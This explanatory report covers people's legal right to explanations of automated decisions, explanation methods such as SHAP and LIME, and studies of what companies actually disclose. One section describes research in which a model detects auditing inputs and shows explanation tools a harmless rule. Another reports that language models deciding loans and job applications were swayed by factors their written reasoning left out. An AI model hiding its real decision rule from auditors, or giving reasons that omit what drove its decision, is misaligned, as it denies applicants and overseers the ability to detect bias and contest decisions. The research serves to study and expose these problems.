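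Regulators can question employers without waiting for an applicant to suspect something. According to Rijo, Spain's data protection authority recently told a company that its AI tool for screening applications needs a risk assessment and real human review before the company starts using it. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for hiring systems.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, in which national authorities examine the same issue in parallel. According to the Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, the authorities will concentrate on tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. They will look at both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. An authority could ask the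 employer in the example how many of the 400 applications a person opened, which no applicant could find out alone. Participation is voluntary, so whether an authority asks will depend partly on the country in which the employer is based.

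## 2017 to 2026: can explanation methods supply what the law asks for?

A company whose software is too complex to read needs another way to find out why the software turned someone down. Computer scientists have published more than 100 methods for doing this. Many of them feed the model altered versions of the person's data and record how the result changes, without examining the model's inner workings. The two best-known kinds, counterfactual explanations and feature attributions, are each based on a short piece of mathematics.

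### Searching for the nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, turns the explanation into a search. Call the applicant's data x, the model f and the score she needs y′. A computer looks for altered data, x′, that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared difference between the altered data's score and the score she needs. The second is the distance between the altered data and her real data. The number λ sets how much the first term counts, and the program raises it until the altered data's score is close enough to the one she needs. The result is an imaginary applicant whom the lender would approve and who differs from her as little as possible.

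Measuring distance requires a common scale, because years at an address and euros are different units. The paper suggests dividing each change by how much that item typically varies from person to person (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two items, which keeps the letter short.

The applicant in the earlier example scored 470 and needed 500. Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 for income, two years for time at an address and one missed payment. An extra €6,000 of income is then a distance of 0.6, one missed payment fewer is 1, and three more years at her address is 1.5. The smallest distance is for income, so the lender will tell her that she needed to earn €34,000. If incomes in the lender's data typically vary by only €5,000, the same raise is a distance of 1.2, and the lender will tell her about the missed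 payment instead. Her data and the model are the same in both cases, but only the second explanation gives her a chance of noticing that one of the missed payments on her record is false.

The program also has to be restricted to answers that make sense. Otherwise, it might report that she would have got the loan with 1.25 missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell met this problem with a small neural network, with 941 adjustable numbers, that they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer answer. With a cruder measure of distance, one student would have needed an impossible earlier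 grade average of 8.4.

After these repairs, the program's explanation for one black student was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 in the exam and been white. That is good evidence that the network used race. But the explanations for white students never included a change of race, although the same network had produced their predictions. According to the paper, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore does not show that race was irrelevant.

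### Dividing up the score

The usual method of feature attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats the items in a person's file as the players:

Contribution of item i = Σ w(s) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

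Here n is the number of items in the file, S is any group of items that leaves out i, and s is the size of that group. v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant with the real applicant's values for the items in S and the average applicant's values for everything else. The square bracket gives the change in the score when item i also switches from the average value to the real applicant's. The sum covers every group S, and the weights w(s) add to 1.

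For missed payments in the loan example, there are four groups to consider:

| Items already switched to her values | Weight | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 590 | 530 | −60 |
| Years at address | 1/6 | 550 | 490 | −60 |
| Income | 1/6 | 570 | 510 | −60 |
| Both | 1/3 | 530 | 470 | −60 |

The weighted average is −60. The same calculation gives −40 for years at the address and −20 for income, which are the figures in the attribution letter. The averaging is unnecessary for a formula that only adds points, because each switch has the same effect whatever came before it.

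It matters when items interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 30 points from anyone with at least two missed payments and less than two years at the same address. The applicant now scores 440. Neither item alone triggers the deduction, so Shapley's formula splits it equally and the contributions become −75, −55 and −20. They still add up to the 150-point gap. But correcting the false missed payment would now raise her score by 70, to 510, and she could not work that out from "missed payments: −75".

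Every extra item doubles the number of mixed applicants. With 20 items there are more than a million, so for many models the software estimates the contributions from a sample.

LIME, a rival method from 2016, explains a decision with a simple formula, called a surrogate, that approximates the model. It generates many fictional applicants who resemble the real one, uses the model to score them, and fits the formula to the scores, giving the closest matches the most weight.

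A surrogate can misdescribe the model. Suppose a lender awards five points for each €1,000 of income up to €28,000 and nothing beyond that, and an applicant earns exactly €28,000. A straight line fitted to invented applicants spread evenly above and below her income would award 2.5 points per €1,000. She would conclude that a raise would help her, but it would add no points. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that some mismatch is unavoidable, because if a readable surrogate matched a model completely, the model itself would have been readable.

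### More than a hundred true answers

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, measured how much choice these methods leave to a lender. They used the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records with 20 items per person. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant with one model and tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision, fewer than half still worked.

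Attributions also varied between methods. The researchers applied four methods to the same model and one person's data from an income survey. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first of the 12 items, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth. In a separate test on medical records, they compared a classifier that was right 96% of the time with one trained on random answers. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible attribution does not show that the model has learned anything.

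In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods explain different things. SHAP compares the applicant with other people, while a counterfactual shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. A lender could remove much of the confusion by stating which kind of explanation its letter gives and whom it compared her with. It would still have to choose among the hundred counterfactuals, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one an applicant most needs to see.

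### Explanations that hide the reason

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company could deliberately make both methods produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on invented people, who often have combinations of values that are rare in real life. The researchers therefore built a model with a detector that predicts whether an input describes a real person. The model applies a discriminatory rule if the detector predicts that the person is real, and a harmless rule otherwise.

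The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two sets and only gender in the third. For the loans, the harmless rule used repayments as a share of income. They built each model with 90% of the records and tested it on the rest. According to their summary, the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any of the test cases.

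A lender would have to commit fraud to do this, and an inspector who read the code could find the detector. Bordt and colleagues were more worried about lenders who break no rules. A bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision can try several respectable methods and send her the explanation that is hardest to dispute. Engineers looking for faults in their own model have no reason to choose explanations this way, so the same methods may work well for them.

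Bordt and colleagues concluded that these explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes. They advise an inspector who can query the model to ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions on men and women. This is sound advice for uncovering discrimination, but it helps a single applicant less because she cannot query the model. An explanation may still help her, since even a carefully chosen letter may mention a false entry in her file.

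### Does a strange reason make the decision wrong?

An honest explanation may reveal something odd, for instance that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that this falls well short of proving that the model is faulty and the refusal should not stand, though the applicant might take it as proof.

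They examined three kinds of explanation, each of which can clash with a common-sense rule. A counterfactual may show that the model treats two very similar people differently. LIME may show that something that ought to help an applicant, such as a higher income, counts against her. Anchors, a method that looks for facts sufficient to determine the model's answer, may show that it refused her on grounds that ought to have led to approval. These rules have exceptions, since a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old. But the researchers proved that even where the rule holds, a clash shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among people like the applicant. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, and this one may still be right about her.

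They identify better grounds for overturning a refusal. She could prove that her data are wrong and that the model would approve her on the correct data. She could also supply facts the model did not use, such as a hospital stay that caused the missed payments.

The remaining ground, which is less familiar, comes from the arbitrary choices involved in training a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. A lender could easily have ended up with a different model that predicts repayment equally well. Suppose it trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. The 70 are wrong if she ought to get the loan and the 30 are wrong if she ought not to, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The argument depends on her data being correct and on the lender having no good reason to trust its own model more than the others.

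An odd explanation is weak evidence on its own, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue. But explanations help an applicant challenge a decision more than their argument suggests, because she has to know what to check before she can prove anything. The 2017 paper recommended counterfactuals partly as a guide to checking one's data.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) looked for the methods that come closest to meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system. The researchers interpret it as requiring explanations that are brief, faithful to the model, and robust, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations and manipulation is difficult.

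They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties of this kind, using the published research. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers then changed every one of them. A formula converts the ratings into scores between 0 and 1, giving partial requirements less weight than mandatory ones. For four of the methods, it produces these results under Article 86:

| Method | Type of explanation | Faithful | Robust | Brief | Overall |
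|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Sufficient facts | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Surrogate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first overall, and the rankings did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights. They say that a high score does not prove compliance. Some ratings look generous: SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had fooled it. More importantly, none of the properties measures what the affected person can do with the explanation. SHAP would get the same 0.80 for "missed payments: −60" whether or not the letter told the applicant how many missed payments the lender had counted.

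### Can people use these explanations?

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several kinds of explanation of an automated credit decision. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is also how the Court of Justice approached the question in 2025.

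This small study collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could use the explanations to find a mistake or win a challenge. Still, an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better with a chart that puzzled specialists. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes similar trouble in earlier research with lawyers, who were used to facts and arguments and did not know what to make of a text in which software had marked the most influential passages.

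Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which found most of the explanations shallow. The most helpful systems let people interact with the explanation, but these were also the rarest. An applicant would probably learn more by trying out different figures than by reading a fixed list of factors.

### Use models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models simple enough to read, so that nobody would have to trust a surrogate, a second model that approximates the first.

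Rudin considers the usual objection to simple models, that they predict less well, largely a myth for well-organised data such as credit records. Some of Bordt and colleagues' results fit that view. On a diabetes dataset, a simple linear model performed about as well as a complex one and agreed with it on 94% of the predictions. But that dataset was small and tidy, and the gap may be wider for raw bank transactions or written applications. Any loss of accuracy also falls partly on applicants. If a lender handles 100,000 applications, losing one percentage point means 1,000 more people either miss out on a loan they could have repaid or get one they can't afford. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is usually bearable in consumer credit.

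A readable model can still be unfair. The 2017 counterfactuals paper cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which relying mainly on factors that people considered fair made the models' results slightly more racially biased and less accurate. A model that an expert can read may still be unclear to the applicant. With 60 factors in the formula, somebody has to choose which ones to put in the letter.

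### Give reasons that would stand up in law

Górski would change the refusal letter whichever model the lender uses. He argues that technical explanations meet the needs of developers, and that sending them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. He compares a lender with a judge. A judge must set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to her conclusion, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert decided. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to justify the refusal itself.

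Such a letter might tell the loan applicant that the bank lends only to people who are likely to repay, that she missed two payments, and why the bank considers missed payments a sign of risk. She could dispute each point, including the bank's reasoning about risk, which an attribution of −60 leaves out.

The justification may not give the real reasons for the decision. If the software refused her mainly because of her short time at her address, an employee could still write a persuasive letter blaming missed payments. Judges can also give reasons other than the ones that moved them, as Górski acknowledges, but they publish their reasoning and a higher court can review it. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification must be based on a faithful description of what the software did and can't replace it.

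### Keep the model and add evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues would let companies keep complex models but give applicants more information and a chance to respond. A lender, for example, would show an applicant her data, let her test a limited number of changes, tell her how often equally good models disagree about her, and consider new facts she submits. The researchers argue that the GDPR already supports much of this, and they link submitting new facts to the right to express one's point of view.

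The researchers concede that this would be expensive. The lender would have to train many models to the same standard and pay people to read the replies. Letting applicants test changes could also expose trade secrets. An applicant who saw the score each time could work out the whole three-item formula from four queries. A lender could reduce this risk by limiting the number of tests or answering only "approved" or "refused". But the researchers argue that the right to contest is close to meaningless without such evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

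A person also has to review any new facts, because a model with no input for illness can't take a hospital stay into account. Such a review can be minimal, as it was with Uber's team in Kraków.

These proposals can be combined. For an ordinary consumer loan, a readable model is probably the best starting point, since it gives the lender accurate facts for a proper justification. Where a complex model predicts better, letting the applicant test changes is more useful to her than another attribution chart.

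### When a language model gives the reasons

A company can also have a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, read an application and decide. The model writes out its reasoning in ordinary prose, so it seems to explain the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reasoning mentions the factors that influenced the decision.

The researchers gave seven language models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another program created pairs of versions of these applications that were meant to differ in only one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. If a change shifted a model's decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, the researchers checked the model's written reasoning. They classed a factor as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of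 the pairs in which the decision had changed.

Every model's decisions were affected by at least one unstated factor. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the pairs with different outcomes. In one pair with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debts as too high for their income in one version and acceptable in the other. The refused applicant would have wasted an appeal arguing about debt. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4 points. All the unstated effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities.

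Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in the reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers, with a correlation below 0.6 in most cases. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether its decision was biased.

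Training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a model trained this way with a similar one that was not, and found the same number of unstated factors in both models' loan decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed more than the other models and often mentioned an applicant's likely background. In loan cases it would add that the background was irrelevant, but this does not prove that the background had no effect on the decision.

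The results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test because the altered versions differed in more than the intended way, and some flawed pairs may have remained. An unstated factor may also be a legitimate one. Each model answered only once per version, so a changed decision in a single pair could be chance, and the evidence comes from the imbalance across hundreds or thousands of applications.

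Asking the language model what would have changed its decision is not a safe alternative. A 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that language models cannot reliably produce minimal counterfactuals, the smallest changes to the input that would have altered their decisions. The changes they suggest are either too large or too small.

A lender might instead keep an ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to draft the letter. Górski thinks this could work, but he warns that the result may be convincing and false, and he wants fixed rules to limit what the language model writes. The lender can at least check the draft against the scoring model. If the draft says that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, an employee can enter that figure and see whether the score reaches 500.

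When the language model made the decision itself, the lender has no separate score to check, but it can remove the stated reason from the application, rerun the application many times and count the refusals. If the model refuses the applicant just as often without the two missed payments, they were not the reason.

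## 2018 to 2026: what people who asked have received

An applicant gets only the explanation that the company decides to send, whatever explanation methods can do. To find out what companies send, researchers and campaigners have made requests themselves or recruited volunteers to make them. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) describes research on access requests as still rare. Most of this research covers the right of access as a whole, with the logic of automated decisions as one item among many.

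### Before the GDPR applied

*Shattering one-way mirrors* (Ausloos and Dewitte, 2018) provides the best baseline. Between February and July 2017, three students on an advanced law course at KU Leuven in Belgium opened accounts with 66 online services, including social networks, shops and sharing platforms. They used each service enough to create some data, asked for a copy of that data under the 1995 Directive, and sent a reminder at least once a month if they heard nothing.

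After five months, 26% of the services had not replied. None of the others gave a complete answer the first time, and 36% of the responses took more than 30 days. The students rated 67% of the responses insufficient and 22% satisfactory.

Some replies show what went wrong. One company asked whether the student wanted it to erase the data. Another told the student to get a court order. An employee of a sharing platform wrote that he couldn't motivate the developers. A second platform replied that it got such questions once or twice a year, never from "real users", and deleted the account along with the data the student had asked to see.

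Ausloos and Dewitte blamed a lack of awareness, organisation and motivation, along with differing national rules. The GDPR dealt with much of the last problem by setting a single one-month deadline, but it could only give companies a reason to fix the others.

The students chose services they used themselves, so the 66 are not a representative sample. They were law students prepared to send reminders for five months, so an ordinary customer would probably have received less. They judged whether an answer was complete by comparing it with the data they had entered and the advertising trackers they could detect on the website. They could not detect data that a company had collected or inferred without their knowledge.

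### Campaigners' requests since 2018

The figures from the GDPR years look no better. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed 121 access requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, counting at most two per company. Companies answered 16.5% satisfactorily and 53.7% incompletely, and ignored about 30%.

The 16.5% figure comes from noyb's cases, which lean towards bad answers because a company that answers properly is less likely to end up in one. Comparing it with the 22% from 2017 therefore doesn't show that companies have got worse. The group also published the figures to oppose a plan to narrow the right of access.

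The analysis is more useful as evidence about large companies. Many of the requests went to technology firms with automated tools for answering them, so these firms can hardly claim to lack staff or a procedure. noyb reports that TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not answered fully after several follow-up requests. Xandr, an advertising broker owned by Microsoft, reported its own response rate to access and deletion requests in 2022 as 0%. The work involved also does not seem to be the main obstacle, since more than 70% of the company data protection officers in a separate noyb survey said that people's data rights did not create a significant workload.

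Worker Info Exchange, the group behind the Amsterdam lawsuits, makes requests on behalf of many drivers and couriers at once. In its 2021 report *Managed by Bots*, it counted more than 500 requests to seven companies, including Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex, and complained of incomplete answers. Drivers who turn to such a group often have a dispute already, so these requests can't show how companies treat workers in general. But the group can compare many drivers' answers and look for patterns that no single driver could see.

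### Asking 26 insurers how they set a price

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest thing to a test of the right to an explanation. The researchers recruited customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer sent their insurer the same short letter in the local language. It cited Article 15(1)(h) and asked how the company determined their home insurance premium, "e.g., mathematical formulæ or descriptive text". The Swedish customers wrote in the winter of 2018–19 and the others between December 2020 and May 2021.

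Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor that affected the price. The other 21 named at least one, most often the address. But the researchers recorded only four companies that explained how they used any factor, and no answer covered everything that an automated price would reasonably depend on. Replies took between two hours and about two and a half months.

One Swedish insurer's letter, which the researchers present as typical, gave only general factors, like the letter in the loan example. The factors were the customer's address, age, household size, claims and time with the company, along with other customers' claims in the same area. The insurer added that it had no obligation to reveal its formulas. If it had recorded a burglary claim that the customer never made, the customer could not have discovered the error from the letter. A Danish insurer instead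 printed the values it had used, such as "Number of people: 2", and the exact price reductions, so its customer could have quickly found a mistake.

None of the insurers told the customer what change would have led to a different price. The Court of Justice suggested in 2025 that this kind of explanation might be enough. Dexe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found such explanations particularly helpful for deciding what to do.

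The researchers partly defend the vague letters. People get by with shallow explanations of most things, and a customer who reads "address" can guess that burglaries in the neighbourhood push up the price. Insurers may have relied on customers knowing this. But the defence fails for what the company has written in her own file, which she most needs explained and can't guess from a general understanding of insurance.

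Several insurers denied that the request applied to them. A Finnish company replied that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee took part in the calculation and had the final say. A Polish insurer said its software had an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function". A Danish company said it did not automate its pricing decisions, but explained in some detail how different factors affected the price.

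The researchers did not inspect how the companies set their prices, so these answers may be true. It is also doubtful whether an ordinary home insurance premium affects anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, and if it doesn't, the insurers may have told their customers more than the law required. Although the figures show how little customers learned, they can't be used to count how many insurers broke the law. Dexe and colleagues were confident of a breach in only three cases, all because of silence or delay.

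Differences between translations of the GDPR may have added to the confusion, but they probably explain little of the vagueness, because the answers did not differ sharply by country. The researchers thought the Swedish, Polish and Finnish versions of Article 15(1)(h) suggested a duty to explain automated decisions in general, while the English and Dutch versions suggested one limited to decisions under Article 22.

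### Two customers, one insurer, two answers

Only one customer wrote to each of the 26 companies, so the exercise could not show whether an insurer would treat another customer the same way. A smaller exercise in Germany offers a little evidence on this. In spring 2021, 12 customers of 11 household insurers sent identical requests about automated decisions. Researchers watched them look for the right address and, later, open the reply. None of the 12 had used the right of access before.

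Two of the people who asked had the same insurer. It told one only which factors influenced the premium, but explained the calculation to the other. The insurer multiplied a rate for each insured risk, which depended on the area, by the floor space, then subtracted discounts and added tax. The explanation a customer receives may therefore depend on which employee handles the request.

Nine of the 11 companies met the one-month deadline. One took just over four months, and one never answered. When that company's customer called after two months, the company said that no employee read emails sent to the address it had published for data protection. Another insurer answered a question about automated decisions by sending a form asking for consent to advertising.

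The best answer came from an insurer that listed the information it used to set the premium and gave figures and percentages for how much that information counted. Two of its competitors refused to disclose comparable information, saying it was a trade secret. The three companies may have used different methods, but they sold much the same product, and the first evidently thought it could explain its prices without seriously harming its business.

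The study had only twelve participants, too few for meaningful percentages, and the researchers supplied the wording of the requests. Without that wording, some participants would probably have given up. They had already spent minutes searching websites for a link, and one insurer had explained their rights in a separate PDF.

A Norwegian test of consumer companies had a similar result. Dexe and colleagues report that Sørum and Presthus (2020) sent requests to 15 companies and that none explained its algorithms or automated decisions. As with the insurers, some of the 15 may have made no decisions that the duty covers.

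No comparable test has covered banks' loan refusals, credit agencies or employers. The closest evidence comes from a survey published in 2022, in which ten respondents, mostly from national authorities, described what companies usually provide when they automate decisions. Seven said that companies did not describe how the algorithm worked, although the law expressly requires information about the logic of solely automated decisions. About half of the respondents from the 21 countries did not answer the question, and those who did gave impressions rather than counts.

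### What claimants won and where they lost

Few disputes reach an authority. In the same survey, only two of the 21 countries reported a complaint about the logic of an automated decision, and one predated the GDPR. The other came from a Spaniard who complained in May 2020 after Caixabank Payments refused him a credit card. Spain's authority agreed that the company had not told him that software made the decision or how it did so, and ordered it to answer in full.

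By 2025 there were enough cases for Metikoš and Ausloos to compare decisions by courts and authorities across the EU. They divide their comparison into scope, content and the balance with other interests, which is a good guide to where claimants succeed.

Claimants mostly lose because they can't show that the right covers their case. BDK Advokati's *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right* describes a case in which an Austrian authority ordered a company to explain the logic of an automated decision, but a court found no evidence that the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The claimants in Munich lost because they could not prove that a bank had relied on their score. The courts in these cases never had to consider whether the explanation was adequate.

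Claimants who get past that stage have usually won disputes over what an explanation must contain. Courts and authorities in Amsterdam, Vienna and Bayreuth all rejected general descriptions. PPC Land noted that the standard an Austrian court applied in May 2025 requires more detail than companies have typically given. Blanket claims of secrecy have failed repeatedly since 2023, although one succeeded in Germany in 2014.

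But winning takes years, as the main disputes described earlier show:

| Who asked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian refused a €10 phone contract | Won an order in 2019 but had no adequate explanation by February 2025 | Over 5 years after the order |
| German refused a loan after a negative SCHUFA report | The Court of Justice held that a score can be a decision, and her case went back to Wiesbaden | 5 years after her complaint |
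| Austrian told that an agency held no scores | Won an order for a proper explanation | Almost 6½ years after the complaint |
| Uber drivers in the Amsterdam cases | Won on appeal, then won penalties because Uber still had not explained | About 3 years after going to court |
| Austrian refused an energy contract | Won an order, which the companies could appeal | Nearly 2 years after the refusal |
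| Austrian whose score a mail-order company looked up | The highest court overturned his earlier win | About 5 years after his request |

These cases are not typical. Most people settle, give up or never complain, and important cases take longer because national courts refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The shortest case in the table is also the most recent, and later claimants may benefit from the answers that earlier claimants had to wait for. Even so, an explanation that takes two years is of little use to someone who needs a loan this year.

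### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

Two German authorities have fined companies specifically for failing to explain credit refusals.

In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. A man with a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income had applied online for a credit card, and the bank's software turned him down. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not say why it considered him a poor risk. The authority found that he could not meaningfully contest the refusal without knowing the reasons. The bank accepted the fine.

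Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. Its software had rejected credit card applications from several customers whose credit was good, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked.

The two fines total €792,000, less than a thousandth of the 2026 fine on Uber. But they are more relevant to the right to an explanation, because each punished a company for what it failed to tell particular people who had asked about their own refusals. The Berlin case showed that a bank can't answer "Why did you refuse me?" with a general account of scoring. The Court of Justice confirmed this two years later.

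In both cities, the people refused had good credit, and the woman in the Austrian phone case had a very good score, so they all had reason to suspect a mistake. The applicant in the loan example missed one payment, so the refusal seems plausible to her, and she is less likely to complain about a vague letter than a man with a high income and a clean record. If other complaints arise in the same way, authorities will mostly hear about refusals that look absurd and miss the wrong decisions that look reasonable.

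### What SCHUFA now publishes

People can now get some information without suing. SCHUFA, which once fought to keep its weights secret, announced a simpler score in 2025. The score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 published criteria, including how long someone has lived at their current address, the age of their oldest credit card, recent applications for credit, and payment defaults. SCHUFA assigns points for each criterion, so people can see how their total is calculated.

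That is close to the letter with the formula in the loan example. Someone who sees points deducted for a default that never happened knows that the entry is false and how many points she lost for it. The German woman who asked SCHUFA about her score in the case decided in 2014 could learn that an entry was false, but not how much it had lowered her score.

An outsider can check that the points add up to the score, but not whether the points are justified. To test whether people who have recently moved repay less often, a researcher would need SCHUFA's repayment records for a large number of people. A regulator could demand those records, but a consumer has to trust the statistics. The points also explain only the score, not the bank's decision. If a bank uses another version of the score or adds its own rules about income, the applicant still has to ask the bank how it decided.

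### Why explanations do not arrive

Generic answers are the best-documented reason why people who asked did not get a useful explanation. They appear among the insurers, in the Berlin and Hamburg cases and in the KSV1870 decision. Before 2025, a company could defend a generic answer by citing the regulators' 2018 guidelines, but it no longer can. Nobody has yet published a test of whether answers have improved.

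Disorganisation probably matters more than lawyers assume. It explains the unread mailbox, the advertising form and the employee who could not get the developers to act. A court ruling on the meaning of "logic involved" does not help someone whose email nobody opens. In the evidence from 2017 and from noyb's cases, more than a quarter of requests went unanswered, though both samples have biases and neither was specifically about automated decisions.

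Companies also commonly claim that a person made the decision. This is the most effective way to refuse an explanation, because it can remove the duty to give one entirely. Nobody knows how often the claim is false. Uber's account of its human review satisfied one court, but the next court asked more searching questions about the reviewers and rejected it. Nobody questioned the insurers who made the same claim to their customers.

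Companies often cite secrecy when they explain little, but it seems to be more an excuse than the cause. Respondents from ten of the 21 countries in the 2022 survey said that companies invoked trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained. The French authority observed that companies sometimes did so without explaining what harm disclosure would do. Among the 26 insurers, however, Dexe and colleagues found that those citing business confidentiality were not necessarily less forthcoming than the rest. Some withheld only the formula and explained much else. Preventing companies from citing secrecy would therefore not necessarily improve their explanations.

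Slow regulators make a bad first answer less risky for a company, though they don't cause it. A company that sends a vague letter can expect most people to stop there, and the Austrian cases show how long it can delay a better answer when someone persists. Guidance has also been late. The 2022 survey found no national guidance devoted to access to the logic of automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations only on 21 April 2026. By then the GDPR had applied for almost eight years.

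Some people never ask because they do not know that software made the decision. They may well be the largest group, but the evidence for this is indirect. The 12 German policyholders had never used the right of access, a sharing platform heard from one or two people a year, and authorities had almost no complaints to report. The same would be true if people knew about their rights but did not think them worth the trouble. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to survey people whom software has refused, and researchers can only find them with the companies' help.

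### What nobody has counted

No test so far has measured the most basic figure, the share of automated refusals that are ever explained to the person refused. Every test began with people who had already decided to ask or whom a researcher had told to ask, and none began with a list of refusals.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people in a year, 1% of them ask why, and the lender answers one request in five properly, so that it explains 20 refusals. If it answered every request properly, it would explain 100, and the other 9,900 people would still get no explanation. These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of people who ask may matter more than the quality of the answers. Researchers have taken some measurements of quality but none of how many people ask. American lenders avoid most of this problem because they must send reasons, or an offer of reasons, with every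 refusal.

No one has compared a large number of explanations with the models behind them to check whether the explanations were true, or counted how many people got a decision changed after receiving one. The tests have included almost no employers, landlords or universities.

A data protection authority could fill much of the gap because it can demand records that researchers cannot. It could pick 500 automated refusals at random from a lender's files, check how many of the applicants had asked for reasons, read the lender's replies, and rerun the model to test whether the stated reasons were accurate.

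## 2023 to 2026: new rights in credit and AI law, and the plan to amend the GDPR

Few people refused through an automated system ask why, and many do not know that one was used. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) should help with both problems, at least for loans. A lender that refuses a consumer after an automated assessment must tell her that the assessment was automated. She is also entitled to an explanation, even if an employee made the final decision. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

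### When automated processing is "involved"

Under the credit directive, a creditor must assess whether a consumer is likely to repay before lending to her. If that assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", Article 18(8) of the final text published by the Council of the EU lets the consumer demand human intervention. The directive defines this as a right to obtain an explanation, to give her own view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation is therefore in the article itself, whereas the GDPR's negotiators left it out of a very similar list in 2015 and put it in a recital.

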